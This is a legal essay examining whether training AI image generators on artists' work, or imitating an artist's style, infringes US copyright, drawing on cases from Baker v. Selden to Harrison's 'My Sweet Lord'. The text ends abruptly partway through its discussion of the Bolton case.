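# Copyright in Style and Copyright in Works: Whether Learning from Art Infringes

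## What does copyright protect, and what does it leave free?

Copyright gives authors control over copies of their particular works, such as paintings, novels or songs, for a limited time. It has never given them control over everything other people learn from those works. An art student can look at a thousand paintings, learn a style from them and paint in it for the rest of her life, and hardly anyone thinks she owes the painters a fee. Since about 2022, companies have offered programs that achieve much the same result by a different method. Engineers collect a billion images or more and use them to train a model, adjusting its internal numbers so that its predictions improve. The trained model then produces new pictures in the style of the old ones. People disagree about whether the law should treat the student and the model alike.

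In late 2022, as Sobel recounts in *Elements of Style* (2024), a Reddit user trained the image generator Stable Diffusion on thirty-two illustrations by Hollie Mengert, an illustrator who works in animation. Stability AI had already trained the generator on billions of images from the web, and the user's additional training was slight. He then posted the result for anyone to download. The pictures it makes have the same overall look as Mengert's but different compositions.

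People who defend this kind of thing reason roughly as follows:

1. Style is free. Copyright covers works, and a manner of painting or writing is not a work.
2. Human learning is free. Anyone may look at a work, remember it and learn from it.
3. Training a model is like human learning in the respects that matter to the law.

If all of this holds, training on copyrighted works does not infringe, and neither do new pictures that share only a style with the training works. Daniel Jeffries made this argument on the social network X in December 2023, saying that writers at the New York Times never paid Ernest Hemingway's estate for learning to write short, sharp sentences. Brauneis (2024), in *Copyright and the Training of Human Authors and Generative Machines*, replies that this is almost certainly factually false, since some of those writers must have bought a Hemingway novel and part of the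 price will have gone to the estate. The reply is a little literal, but it is right that the law can let everyone learn from a book without letting everyone have the book for free. The Copyright Alliance, a group that speaks for rights holders, rejects the comparison with human learning altogether, and its *5 Takeaways from the Copyright Office's Report on Generative AI Training* lists the comparison under the heading of false narratives.

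Each premise could fail while the others hold, and different evidence bears on each, so they need to be tested one at a time. American judges have not finished testing them, and the question of training was still open in the US courts as of 5 November 2026 (Williams, 2026, *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*).

### Works, copies and rights

American copyright law, set out in the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights*, depends on the distinction between a work and a copy. A work is what an author creates. A copy is a material object that holds the work in fixed form and from which people can perceive or reproduce it, either directly or with a machine. The House of Representatives committee behind the 1976 Copyright Act explained, in notes included with section 102 of the Code, that an author writes a literary work, and a book is one kind of copy of that work, as is a reel of microfilm or a stack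 of punched cards. A painter's original canvas is also a copy, the first one made of the work.

The bar for protection is low. A work must be original and fixed, and the committee said explicitly that originality does not require novelty, ingenuity or artistic merit. To be fixed, a work must be embodied in a form stable enough for people to perceive it for more than a transitory time. The committee meant to exclude images shown briefly on a screen and anything a computer's memory holds only for a moment. That exclusion does not cover a file stored on a server for weeks.

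Section 106 of the U.S. Code's copyright title gives a copyright owner the exclusive rights to reproduce the work in copies, to prepare derivative works (translations, film versions and other adaptations), to distribute copies to the public, and to perform or display the work publicly. It also gives owners of sound recordings a separate right over digital transmission. An adaptation infringes only if it incorporates some portion of the earlier work; the committee thought that a piece of music inspired by a novel normally would not infringe.

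As Brauneis points out, the exclusive rights do not cover reading, looking at a picture, or playing a record at home, so a person who does these things needs neither permission nor a defence. That is most of what people mean when they call human learning free, and the freedom comes from the limits of those rights. Congress never wrote a general rule that learning excuses copying. The House committee considered a specific exemption for educational and scholarly copying, but its notes to section 107 of the U.S. Code's copyright title kept to its earlier view that the exemption was not justified.

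### Ideas and expression

The right to reproduce a work covers much more than exact copies. In the committee's account, a person can infringe by imitating or simulating a work, and even a version that departs widely from the original infringes if its maker took the author's "expression" and not just the author's "ideas". Whether a version infringes therefore depends heavily on the idea–expression distinction, the rule that copyright covers the particular way a work presents its content but not the ideas, facts or methods in it.

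In America the rule goes back to *Baker v. Selden*, a dispute about book-keeping that the U.S. Supreme Court decided on 19 January 1880. Charles Selden had published a book that explained a new system of accounts and included sample forms made up of ruled lines and headings. The system gave the same results as double-entry book-keeping but showed the business of a whole day, week or month on one page or two facing pages. Baker sold account books that used much the same system but had differently arranged columns and different headings. Selden's side, which won in the lower court, argued that nobody could use the system without ruling substantially the same lines, and that those lines were part of the copyrighted book.

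Justice Bradley, writing for the Supreme Court, rejected the claim. His opinion, which WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, publishes in full, separates the book from the art it explains. Selden could stop people from reprinting his explanation, but not from using his accounting method, even if that meant ruling similar lines. Bradley reasoned that people publish books on useful arts to spread useful knowledge, which would be pointless if readers committed piracy by using what they had read. He added that anyone who wants a monopoly over a method must apply for a patent, so that an examiner can check that the method is new. Nobody examines a copyright for novelty, so letting one confer a monopoly over a method would be "a surprise and a fraud upon the public".

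Bradley wrote that the author of a book on perspective gets no exclusive right to the ways of drawing it teaches, even if nobody had known of them before. He made an exception, however, for ornamental designs and for pictures "addressed to the taste". Their form, he wrote, is their essence, and their purpose is the pleasure of contemplating them. *Baker* therefore leaves everyone free to use the technique of perspective, but it doesn't settle whether the look of one artist's pictures is a technique of that sort or the form that copyright protects.

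Primary Sources on Copyright, a scholarly archive covering 1450 to 1900, links the timing of the case to the expansion of copyright. In its account, copyright began as a limited right to reprint a text, too narrow to need doctrines restricting it. As lawyers pushed to extend that right in new directions, judges developed rules to limit it, including the idea–expression distinction and fair use.

Congress restated the distinction in 1976 in section 102(b), which denies protection to any idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation, concept, principle or discovery, whatever form an author gives it. Judges in the western United States can give jurors a plainer version, the Ninth Circuit's *Copyright—Subject Matter—Ideas and Expression*, under which authors can copyright only the expression of an idea or fact, and not, for instance, the names and addresses in a telephone directory. Article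 9(2) of the World Trade Organization's *Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights* (TRIPS, 1994) sets much the same rule for members. It extends copyright to expressions but not to ideas, procedures, methods of operation or mathematical concepts.

The word "style" appears in neither list, so the claim that style is free to use depends on classing it with ideas and methods. Sobel, for one, denies that it always belongs there.

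Copyright law separates style from expression mainly because later authors need materials to build with. Creative Commons, the non-profit organisation known for its free licences, made this case in *The Complex World of Style, Copyright, and Generative AI* in March 2023. It argued that if Nirvana and Pearl Jam had owned the sound of grunge, the later band Silverchair might have been in legal trouble, and that if somebody had owned the anime style, the American series *Avatar: The Last Airbender* might never have existed. Owning a song keeps only that song from other musicians, while owning a genre would keep from them every song they might have written in it. This is a good argument about genres, but a single illustrator's style is a harder case because other artists can do without it more easily than they can do without grunge. Creative Commons also concedes that the line between style and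 expression can be fuzzy.

### What a claimant has to prove

To win an infringement suit, the owner of a valid copyright must prove that the defendant copied from the work and that the copying went far enough to count as improper appropriation. Brauneis takes the core of this test from *Arnstein v. Porter*, a 1946 federal appeals court decision. American lawyers often call the second requirement substantial similarity, meaning that the later work must have taken enough protected expression from the earlier one.

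Because the owner must prove actual copying, independent creation never infringes. Two photographers who have never heard of each other can publish nearly identical pictures of the same bridge, and neither has a claim against the other. (Patent law is harsher. An inventor who reaches a patented device entirely alone can still infringe the patent.)

Learning from a work is different from creating independently of it. Brauneis gives the example of a journalist who picks up short, sharp sentences from a Hemingway novel and later writes a news article full of sentences with the same grammatical structures. She cannot say that she created the article independently of the novel. The article still does not infringe, because it is almost certainly not substantially similar to the novel or to any part of it. If that is right, authors who learn from other people's works routinely meet half of the test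 for infringement, and they are protected because they took grammar, technique, or something else that copyright leaves free. The freedom to learn therefore depends heavily on the idea–expression distinction.

A defendant who did take protected expression may still have a defence. In the United States the most important one is fair use, which permits some unauthorised copying. Congress listed four factors for judges to weigh, and the U.S. Copyright Office's *Fair Use Index* has a plain explanation of each:

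- The purpose and character of the use: courts look more kindly on non-profit educational uses, and on "transformative" ones, which add something new with a further purpose or a different character and do not substitute for the original.
- The nature of the work: copying from a novel or a song is harder to justify than copying from a news item.
- The amount taken: less is better, though courts have sometimes excused the use of an entire work and sometimes condemned the use of a small but central part.
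- The effect on the market: courts ask whether the use displaces sales of the original, and whether it could do substantial harm if it became widespread.

There is no formula for combining these factors. The House committee called fair use an equitable rule of reason, thought a general definition impossible, and wanted judges to be free to adapt the doctrine while technology was changing fast. AI developers rely on fair use because, according to Brauneis, no other exception in the American statute is broad and vague enough to cover the copying of millions or billions of files.

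### Three places to look for infringement

A generative model could involve infringement in the copies developers make for training, in the model itself, or in its output. Arguments about AI and art often shift between these questions, but a good answer to one may not apply to the others.

To train a model, developers download files from the web, store them on their own servers and run them through a learning algorithm. Brauneis thinks this is almost certainly prima facie infringement, meaning infringement unless a defence applies. The files contain whole works, so nobody has to argue about similarity. The legal scholar Oren Bracha has objected that the files are not "copies" in the statutory sense because people generally never see them. Brauneis replies that the definition requires only that people could perceive the work with the aid of a machine, and anyone with access to the server could.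 Deleting the files afterwards does not help either. The US Copyright Office took that position in the part of its *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* on training, released in a pre-publication version on 9 May 2025, according to the law firm Cline Williams in *U.S. Copyright Office Releases Part Three in Series on Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

The remaining question is fair use, where the comparison with human learning has to hold up. The freedom of style cannot settle the matter alone, since someone who copies a whole painting to study its style has still copied a whole painting. One federal appeals court has now ruled on training. Law360 reported in *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* that the court ruled against a start-up that built a legal search tool with material derived from a competitor's case summaries, but that the judges stressed that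 theirs was not a generative AI case.

The finished model is also a file, made up mainly of weights, the numbers set during training. If someone can recover a training work from those weights, the file starts to resemble a copy as the statute defines it, a material object from which a machine can reproduce a work. The Copyright Office considered whether models themselves might infringe on this ground, as lawyers at Perkins Coie noted in *Copyright Office Stakes Out Position on Use of Works for AI Training*. If they did, the Reddit user who offered his model for download would have been handing out copies of Mengert's illustrations, even if nobody ever used the model to make a picture. But the weights would have to contain the illustrations in some recoverable form, which only measurement can show.

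The ordinary test for infringement applies to the pictures a model produces. Sobel treats liability for outputs separately from liability for training, and a developer could win on one and lose on the other. Actual copying is easy to show for the Mengert model because it was trained on thirty-two of her illustrations. Improper appropriation is harder to show. Sobel sets four of Mengert's works beside four of the model's pictures, and the similarity is in their overall look. Mengert's claim would depend on whether such a look is an idea that anyone may use or expression that belongs to her.

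## Is an artist's style protected by copyright?

*Copyrighting Style* (Buccafusco, 2025) finds that the US federal courts that have considered this question are equally split, although they agree that the idea–expression distinction should decide it. Buccafusco thinks style is both idea and expression, which is probably right but doesn't help a judge much. The question is hard partly because people use the word "style" to mean several different things.

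### Genre, artist and work

Sobel distinguishes three senses of "style", and the legal answer differs considerably between them. The word can mean the style of a genre, such as pointillism or Romantic music; the style of one artist, meaning the features by which people recognise a picture they have never seen before as hers; or, most narrowly, the style of a single work. The answer is simple for genres, which copyright does not protect. In 2020 a federal judge in Michigan rejected a plaintiff's claim to own the copyright in the anime art style. Sobel thinks the usual rule about style is wrong as a general statement, but accepts it where style just means genre.

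The philosopher Richard Wollheim drew a related contrast between general and individual styles in his 1979 essay *Pictorial Style: Two Views*. General styles, such as Classicism, are categories that art historians devise to sort pictures and can redraw when their interests change. An individual style belongs to one painter. Wollheim thought it had psychological reality, meaning that a painter forms it in herself and that it explains why her pictures look as they do. This helps the artist's case by making a personal style an achievement and more than a label. But it also makes the style a lasting ability to paint in a certain manner, and an ability looks more like the processes and methods that Congress excluded from copyright than like a work.

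The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in *The Status of Style* (1975), an essay that Sobel relies on, against separating content, as what a picture shows, from style, as how it shows it. If one historian habitually writes about battles and another about social change, they differ in what they say, but readers would still count that difference as part of each historian's style. Sobel mentions a painter whose style partly consisted of painting women in cafés. Style can also change what a work conveys. For example, "Amazing Grace" would convey something different at a funeral if it were played as a fast polka.

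An artist's style resembles both expression, which copyright protects, and a method, which it does not. Style is the manner in which she expresses something, but it is also a procedure she applies to one subject after another. Sobel defines style as the cumulative effect of many expressive choices by a particular artist, which allows for both views. For example, anyone may paint in watercolour, but watercolour may also be one of the many choices that together give a picture its look.

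### Cases for the usual rule

The usual rule is that copyright does not protect an artist's style. A well-known statement of it comes from *Dave Grossman Designs, Inc. v. Bortin* (1972), a case in the U.S. District Court, N.D. Illinois, in which a Missouri company accused the makers of similar statues of children of infringing ten copyrights. Judge Will explained that Picasso might own the copyright in a Cubist portrait, but any other artist may paint in the Cubist manner, and even paint the same subject, so long as she does not substantially copy Picasso's specific expression. This example is easier than many real disputes because many painters shared the Cubist genre, and it helps less when only one artist works in a particular manner.

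*Franklin Mint Corp. v. National Wildlife Art Exchange, Inc* (1978), decided by the U.S. Court of Appeals, Third Circuit, concerned a painter's own style. In 1972 Albert Earl Gilbert, a nationally known wildlife artist, painted a watercolour called "Cardinals on Apple Blossom", working from slides, photographs, sketches and two stuffed birds. Ralph Stewart bought it with a cheque for $1,500, marked as covering all rights, and his company, National, issued 300 prints. In 1975 Gilbert agreed to paint four bird pictures for Franklin Mint, and National claimed that one of them, "The Cardinal", infringed its copyright. Gilbert had used some of the same slides and sketches for the new painting, along with new ones, but not the stuffed birds.

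Gilbert painted another cardinal in the courtroom during the trial. After looking at it and hearing extensive testimony, the judge found that Gilbert had not copied the earlier picture. The appeals court agreed. It held that an artist may return to the same source for another original painting, but that copying a picture from memory is as objectionable as tracing it.

The appeals judges also thought that a realistic picture of a bird has only a weak copyright, because its expression and subject matter converge. Two accurate paintings of a cardinal will show similar plumage and posture. The judges contrasted this with Monet's paintings of Rouen Cathedral, in which viewers can easily distinguish the building from the effect Monet created. Sobel, following the legal scholar Rebecca Tushnet, objects that this confuses a realistic style with reality. No live cardinal is flat, motionless, shadowless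 and surrounded by pure white. People overlook these conventions of bird painting because they are used to them.

The objection is sound, but Gilbert should have won anyway. If the copyright he sold for $1,500 had covered his manner of painting birds, he would have lost the right to paint them in the only way he knew. Any system that let artists own a personal style would have this problem, because artists routinely sell and assign copyrights. The remark about Monet is less helpful to people who cite *Franklin Mint* to show that anyone may use a style, because it suggests that the more distinctive an artist's manner is, the stronger the copyright will be in each picture that has it.

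*Yankee Candle v. Bridgewater Candle* (2001) was a dispute between two candle makers over their labels. Yankee had used photographs that ran to the edge of the label. The First Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that copyright did not protect this "particular style of photography." "Style" here meant one very common design decision. An illustrator's look involves many decisions, so the case does not settle much about illustrators.

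### The New Yorker cover

Saul Steinberg's "View of the World from 9th Avenue" appeared on the cover of the New Yorker on 29 March 1976. Fisher (2014), in *Steinberg Illustrations*, describes it as a drawing in ink, pencil, coloured pencil and watercolour. It looks west over a few detailed blocks of Manhattan to the Hudson River. Beyond the river, the rest of the United States is a small, nearly empty patch, with the Pacific and three landmasses representing Asia behind it.

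Columbia Pictures later needed a poster for *Moscow on the Hudson*, a film about a Muscovite who defects in New York. Its art director bought a copy of Steinberg's poster, hung it in his office, and told the artist he had hired to use it to make the design more recognisably New York. The finished poster shows the view east over Manhattan and the Atlantic to Moscow, with the film's three main characters in front. In *Steinberg v. Columbia Pictures Industries, Inc* (1987), the U.S. District Court, S.D. New York, ruled for Steinberg without a trial.

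Copyright did not protect some of the similarities. Columbia was free to use the idea of a map of the world as a self-centred city-dweller sees it, and to draw pedestrians, lamp posts and water towers, since anyone drawing New York streets might include them. Both posters used the typeface that people associate with the New Yorker. Copyright does not cover typefaces, although Judge Stanton thought this one reinforced the impression of copying.

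The similarities that counted included the sketchy, whimsical style that had become one of Steinberg's hallmarks. The judge called the stylistic relationship striking and, "since style is one ingredient of 'expression'", significant. Both posters show about four city blocks in detail and become sparser towards the background. Both have a narrow band of blue wash for the sky and a band of red for the horizon. Both show a view straight down a wide two-way street that crosses two avenues before it reaches a river. An artist need not draw Manhattan this way, since most of its cross streets are one-way. Columbia's artist also lettered the street names in childlike, spiky capitals like Steinberg's, and the judge could see no reason for this except that Steinberg had done it.

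He found the strongest similarity in the drawing of the blocks. Many of the cars, water towers and buildings in one picture could pass for those in the other. Steinberg had invented his buildings, so the resemblance could not have come from both artists drawing the same streets. Columbia's artist had even imitated the mistakes in Steinberg's shadows.

Sobel reads the decision as focused on the stylistic relationship. That seems too strong, since a judge who gave style no weight could still have found infringement in the invented buildings and the faulty shadows. Judge Stanton's treatment of other posters also weighs against Sobel's reading. Steinberg conceded that people had published numerous posters of other places in the same manner, and Columbia argued that his failure to object should count against him. The judge replied that those posters were at most derivative of Steinberg's idea,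 that nothing showed they infringed, and that, unlike Columbia's, none was a close copy. So a publisher could apparently draw another city in Steinberg's manner. The decision supports counting style when someone has also copied much else, but gives little support to a claim to style alone.

Columbia also argued that thin bands of primary colour are a traditional Japanese technique. Judge Stanton answered with Justice Holmes's rule, from a 1903 case, that others are free to copy the original but "not free to copy the copy". The judges in *Franklin Mint* had quoted the same rule in Gilbert's favour, because he had gone back to the birds. The rule is rather harsh when applied to a technique, because many artists learn old techniques from recent pictures, and *Baker v. Selden* allows someone who learns a method from a copyrighted book to use it.

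### How judges compare two works

Steinberg could point the judge to copied shadows. When two pictures share only a look, the plaintiff has no such specific detail to point to, and more depends on how the court compares them. American courts mostly use versions of two tests, each with one stage based on analysis and another based on impressions.

The older one comes from *Arnstein v. Porter*, in which the songwriter Ira Arnstein accused Cole Porter of plagiarism. Lawyers may dissect the two works and call experts to show that the defendant copied, but this evidence is irrelevant to whether he took too much. On that question, the jury must decide whether he took so much of what pleases ordinary listeners that he took something belonging to the plaintiff. The court reasoned that a composer's income comes from the public's liking for the music, so ordinary listeners should decide whether somebody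 has taken it.

In *Sid & Marty Krofft Television Productions, Inc. v. McDonald's Corporation* (1977), the U.S. Court of Appeals, Ninth Circuit, used two tests for similarity. The "extrinsic" test compares ideas using criteria that can be listed, such as the type of artwork, the materials, the subject and the setting, and experts can help apply it. The "intrinsic" test compares expression and depends on the response of an ordinary reasonable person, without using experts or breaking the works into parts. The court wanted to ensure that taking an idea would never be enough for infringement. Otherwise, it said, the owner of the copyright in a cheap plaster nude could threaten everyone who later made a statue of a nude.

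The Kroffts had created *H. R. Pufnstuf*, a children's television series set on an island with moving trees and talking books. In 1970 an advertising agency wrote to them about basing a McDonald's campaign on the series, and acknowledged that it would have to pay them for designs. It then told them the campaign had been cancelled, when it had already won the account and was going ahead, with former Krofft employees designing the costumes and sets. After the commercials appeared, the Kroffts could not get new licensing deals, and the Ice Capades replaced the Pufnstuf characters with the McDonald's ones.

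McDonald's admitted taking the idea of a fantasyland full of fanciful characters from the television series H.R. Pufnstuf, but argued that the details differed. Pufnstuf wore a dragon suit with a cummerbund and a medal marked "mayor", while Mayor McCheese wore pink tails and a diplomat's sash. The judges did not believe that an ordinary person, let alone a child, would notice that difference in clothing. They upheld the jury's finding of infringement because the commercials had captured the "total concept and feel" of the series.

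The phrase "total concept and feel" came from a 1970 case about greeting cards, and judges have used it widely since. It is hard to reconcile with section 102(b), which expressly excludes concepts from copyright protection. It also seems to invite jurors to find infringement whenever two works give them the same feeling. Some judges have tried to limit its use. Sobel quotes a 2003 appeals decision that has the court first identify what is original in the work, then treats the phrase as a reminder not to compare parts only in isolation. In 2004 a federal judge in Washington held that similar writing styles may contribute to the total concept and feel of two works, but that copyright does not protect a writing style alone. Creative Commons takes nearly the same view of art. It cites *Malden Mills v. Regency Mills*, in which an appeals court counted a shared "style of representation" among several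 similarities, and concludes that style can contribute to substantial similarity but is never enough on its own.

In *Williams v. Gaye*, the case that worried musicians, a jury found that Robin Thicke and Pharrell Williams had copied Marvin Gaye's "Got to Give It Up" in their song "Blurred Lines". The Ninth Circuit upheld the verdict in 2018. Thicke had said in several interviews that Gaye's song directly inspired theirs. Judge Nguyen, who dissented, wrote that the two songs differed in melody, harmony and rhythm, and that the majority had let Gaye's family do "what no one has before: copyright a musical style". The majority called this hyperbole and denied that its decision let anyone copyright a musical style or "groove".

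Sobel sees this exchange as part of a pattern in which judges tend to call a shared feature "style" when they have decided that copyright does not protect it, and something else when they have decided that it does. Two law professors also disagreed about the verdict. Tim Wu wanted the courts to throw it out, while Joseph Fishman argued that it was consistent with earlier decisions. The decision is a weak precedent for owning a style, since the majority expressly disclaimed that result. Musicians still have reason to be nervous, because a jury that compares two songs by feel may be hard to overrule. In *Krofft*, the Ninth Circuit repeated its earlier remark that the vaguer the test, the less inclined it is to intervene.

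Separating idea from expression is harder still in pictures. The Ninth Circuit has observed that novels and films have a short list of elements, such as plot, themes, dialogue and characters, but that music and art objects do not. In *Mannion v. Coors Brewing Co* (S.D.N.Y. 2005), a beer company had almost certainly imitated a photographer's picture of a basketball star for its billboards. Judge Kaplan, in a passage that Sobel quotes, doubted that anyone can separate an artwork's idea from its expression. Two writers can explain special relativity in different words, so a judge can separate the theory from the wording. But an artist's idea is partly to show a particular subject in a particular way, so removing the expression also removes part of the idea.

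Piet Mondrian's mature style, according to the reference-book description that Sobel quotes, consists of the simplest combinations of straight lines, right angles, primary colours, and black, white and grey. Everyone is free to use each of these elements, so a lawyer who dissects the style and strikes out whatever is free will strike out everything. Yet anyone who has seen a few Mondrians can recognise another, because the look comes from how the elements combine. Sobel adds that some of the difficulty lies with lawyers, who are trained in words, since art historians have a precise vocabulary for composition, line and tone. That vocabulary might help a judge describe the combination, but she would still have to decide how much of it a later artist may take.

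### When choices combine

Sobel's own argument starts from the claim that the slogan "you can't copyright style" is ambiguous. If "style" means genre, the slogan is true. If it means whatever part of a work's manner is unprotectable, the slogan is a tautology. If it means every combination of expressive choices that people call style, the slogan is false, because a combination can be protected expression even when each choice on its own is not. It is settled law that such combinations can be protected. In *Three Boys Music v. Bolton*, for example, the Ninth Circuit upheld an infringement finding based on a combination of five musical elements, none of which copyright would have protected alone. Neither Sobel nor the decisions give a formula for when a combination of unprotected elements becomes protected.

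This is enough to show that the style of a single work can be part of what its copyright covers. An artist's style is a further step, because it runs through many works, and copyright owners normally have to show that the defendant's work is substantially similar to a particular one. Sobel replies that courts sometimes look across several works:

- A federal judge in California stopped Honda from showing a commercial with a Bond-like hero. He found that James Bond had acquired his traits over sixteen films, and most of the similarities he listed did not come from any one of them.
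- The Ninth Circuit held that the Batmobile is a copyrightable character, although its appearance had varied over decades of comics, television and film.
- The Second Circuit considered a trivia book with 643 questions drawn from eighty-four episodes of *Seinfeld*, and added up the copying from all of them. A judge in New York later treated the seven Harry Potter novels in the same way.

Visual artists who have tried this have done worse. In *Hayuk v. Starbucks* (2016), a painter claimed that a Starbucks advertising campaign had taken the total concept and feel of several of her pictures, which arrange bright colours in triangles, quadrilaterals and circles. The judge required her to identify a particular picture that the campaign resembled, and thought she was in effect claiming that Starbucks had copied her style or ideas. In *Kroencke v. General Motors* (2003), another New York judge refused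 to compare an advertisement with an artist's whole output where the works had little in common beyond "style".

Sobel notes that no appeals court has endorsed these refusals in a precedential opinion. The Second Circuit affirmed *Kroencke* only in a summary order, in which it called style one of many considerations in assessing similarity. But Sobel's examples of success nearly all involve fictional characters or continuous series. In the closest example from visual art, a photographer's suit over a music video, the judge claimed to treat the photographs collectively but then matched three of them to three scenes. The *Seinfeld* judges said that the defendants would have had a stronger case if they had taken fragments from eighty-four unrelated programmes. A painter's separate portraits are more like unrelated programmes than like episodes of one. A style also has no continuing identity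 like that of Bond, who is the same man in every film.

Sobel's more ambitious reply is that the boundaries of a work are flexible. For example, Manet cut up a large canvas after critics harshly criticized it, and two of the pieces are now separate paintings. Congress deliberately left "works of authorship" undefined, and judges consider commercial practice and the author's intentions when they decide a work's boundaries. Sobel imagines an artist who has made 500 oil paintings in an original style, and a new picture by someone else that doesn't resemble any one of them closely enough to infringe. He then supposes that the artist has also published all 500 in a coffee-table book, and that a reasonable jury could find the new picture substantially similar to the book. The new picture would infringe in the second situation but not in the first, although it and the paintings are the same in both.

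The example shows that artists could easily get around a rule tied to the single work by binding their pictures into a book. It is less convincing as an argument that a style running through 500 pictures is expression. Sobel stipulates that the new picture is substantially similar to the book, but the other side disputes that a shared style could ever create that similarity. Sobel concedes that such similarity might be uncommon in practice.

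### The cost to other artists

Sobel describes what judges have done and does not recommend that the law protect style. Sobel says there are powerful arguments for narrower copyright and for confining claims to a single work. Sobel also calls the Bond decision unfortunate, reasoning that reminding viewers of James Bond is not the same as copying him. A reader could accept Sobel's description and still think that judges should not protect style.

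Courts mostly do not find infringement when a later artist makes new compositions in another artist's style. Genres are free for anyone to use, and decisions so far suggest that an individual artist's style generally is too, though no high court has made this a firm rule. Imitating the style of a single work is riskier, because an artist who also copies enough of the work's arrangement can infringe.

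The main argument against going further is the effect on human artists. *Nimmer on Copyright*, a leading treatise, warns that the broader the series of works an owner may add together, the more new expression the copyright will suppress. Creative Commons gives the example of superhero comics, where readers can tell Jack Kirby's drawing from Todd McFarlane's even when both draw Spider-Man. Kirby is one of the most influential artists in comics history, so many others have drawn somewhat like him. If he had owned his style as well as his drawings, they would have needed permission from him, and later from whoever had bought his copyrights. They could seldom have claimed independent creation, because they had all read the comics. The test for similarity also doesn't depend on what tool the imitator used, so a rule broad enough to give Hollie Mengert a claim over any picture with her general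 look, whatever its composition, would reach a young illustrator who had learned to draw by studying her work.

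## When does a person who learns from a work infringe it?

An illustrator who studies Hollie Mengert's pictures for a year and then draws in much the same style has probably not infringed any copyright. She may look at the pictures and remember them, but she may not photocopy them all for study, so the usual explanation that learning is always allowed is too broad. If she later reproduces one of the pictures from memory, she is liable even if she sincerely believes she invented it.

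### Reading and looking

The freedom to read and look holds even when the copy is pirated. As Brauneis explains, somebody is liable for a pirated book or an unlicensed film screening, but it is the person who copied the book or showed the film, and not the reader or the viewer. (Someone who downloads a pirated film makes a new copy and may be liable for that.)

Grimmelmann (2016) points out in *Copyright for Literate Robots* that ordinary reading of printed works made no new copies and so did not involve the copyright owner's rights. A computer, however, copies a file into its working memory before displaying it, and in *MAI Systems v. Peak Computer* the Ninth Circuit held that loading software into working memory counts as reproducing it. Litman (1994) objected in *The Exclusive Right to Read* that, on this view, everyone who reads anything on a screen reproduces it, which would give copyright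 owners control over reading.

Nimmer (1996) was less alarmed in *Brains and Other Paraphernalia of the Digital Age*. Someone who buys a book on a disc has an implied licence to load it, and copyright owners controlled access to works long before computers. Disney released *Snow White* in 1937 and had still not sold copies to the public in 1990, so it could charge families again each time the film returned to cinemas. One bookshop charged customers a dollar to look inside Madonna's book *Sex*. These examples show control over access, but not a right against the person who looks, since a child who slipped into *Snow White* without a ticket wronged the cinema but did not infringe copyright.

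### Could a memory be a copy?

The statute defines a copy as a material object in which a work is fixed for more than a transitory time and from which people can perceive or reproduce the work. This definition does not expressly exclude brains. A person can remember a poem for sixty years and write it down at any time, so a literal reading comes close to treating her brain as a copy.

In 1996, Nimmer asked whether a person's memory could count as a copy of a work. He imagined a poet making up a poem aloud for a listener with perfect recall, and President Clinton improvising on the saxophone in a Prague café for someone who could play it all back. American copyright protects neither performance, because nobody has fixed it. But if a brain can hold a copy, the listener's memory might fix it. Nimmer also mentioned a case in which the judges suggested, in passing, that a court might order a defendant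 to re-create lost music if she had stolen and destroyed the only copies, had memorized the works, and was the only person able to restore them. He left the question open, and much of his article is playful.

The statute's wording does not clearly settle whether a memory is a copy, but treating it as one would have absurd consequences. A schoolchild who learned a poem by heart would have reproduced it without permission, and because American judges may order the destruction of infringing copies, the child's memory could be subject to such an order. A better reading is that a person who recites a poem is performing it, and is not an object from which others read it. The decisions on copying from memory fit this reading. In each of them the claimant complained about a new song, and nobody asked the judge to find that the composer had infringed by remembering the old one.

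### Songs that came back

The judges in *Franklin Mint* likened copying a picture from memory to tracing it. Judges in music cases have gone further and held composers liable for copying songs they did not know they were remembering.

The first was Jerome Kern. The owner of "Dardanella", a popular song of the early 1920s, claimed that Kern had taken its accompaniment for his own song "Kalua". Both songs repeat the same short figure over and over, and the defendants could find no earlier popular music that used it. Judge Learned Hand gave Kern the benefit of the doubt about his honesty in *Fred Fisher, Inc. v. Dillingham*, which Cronin reprints with a comment in *298 F. 145 (S.D.N.Y. 1924)*. Hand thought an established composer would hardly have risked his reputation for an accompaniment that contributed little to the success of "Dardanella".

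But Kern had certainly heard "Dardanella" not long before, and Hand could not otherwise explain why the two figures were effectively identical. "Everything registers somewhere in our memories," he wrote, and he held that copying from memory without realizing it was no excuse. He reasoned that copyright is a right to stop others from copying, whether or not they do so in good faith. The defendants had also found nearly the same figure in an old arrangement of a piece by Weber, but this did not help them, because nothing suggested that either composer had taken it from there. Hand thought the dispute trivial. He awarded $250, the statutory minimum, and refused to make the defendants pay the plaintiff's legal fees.

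George Harrison's case is better known and cost much more. The owner of "He's So Fine", which the Chiffons recorded in 1962, sued over Harrison's 1970 song "My Sweet Lord". Access was easy to prove because Harrison knew the song. It had been number one in America for five weeks and a hit in England while the Beatles were topping the charts there. Owen (1976), in *Bright Tunes Music Corp. v. Harrisongs Music, Ltd*, found the similarity in a sequence of two short phrases. "He's So Fine" has the first phrase four times and then the second phrase four times. "My Sweet Lord" has the first four times and the second three times, with a passage of about the same length in place of the fourth. Neither phrase was new, but Harrison's own expert had never come across that sequence elsewhere. Both songs also had the same grace note, a brief ornamental note, in the same place.

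Owen, who tried the case without a jury, questioned Harrison about how he wrote the song. Harrison had left a press conference in Copenhagen and begun fitting the words "Hallelujah" and "Hare Krishna" to two guitar chords. The melody took its final form about a week later in a London studio, while the singer Billy Preston was recording it, and Harrison could not say which of them had first come up with the notes. Owen believed him, and concluded that the combination of notes had pleased Harrison because "his subconscious knew it already had worked" in a song he did not consciously remember. Owen cited no psychological evidence for this, though the similarity needed some explanation. The court first set damages at $1,599,987 and later reduced them to $587,000.

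*Three Boys Music v. Bolton* rested on much weaker evidence of access. In 1990 the singer Michael Bolton and Andrew Goldmark wrote "Love Is a Wonderful Thing". The Isley Brothers had recorded a song with the same title in 1964, and their record company released it as a single in 1966, when Bolton was thirteen. It never reached the American top hundred, and it didn't appear on an album or compact disc until 1991. Bolton denied ever having heard it, and three experts in rhythm and blues, including the Motown songwriter Lamont Dozier, testified that they had never heard of it.

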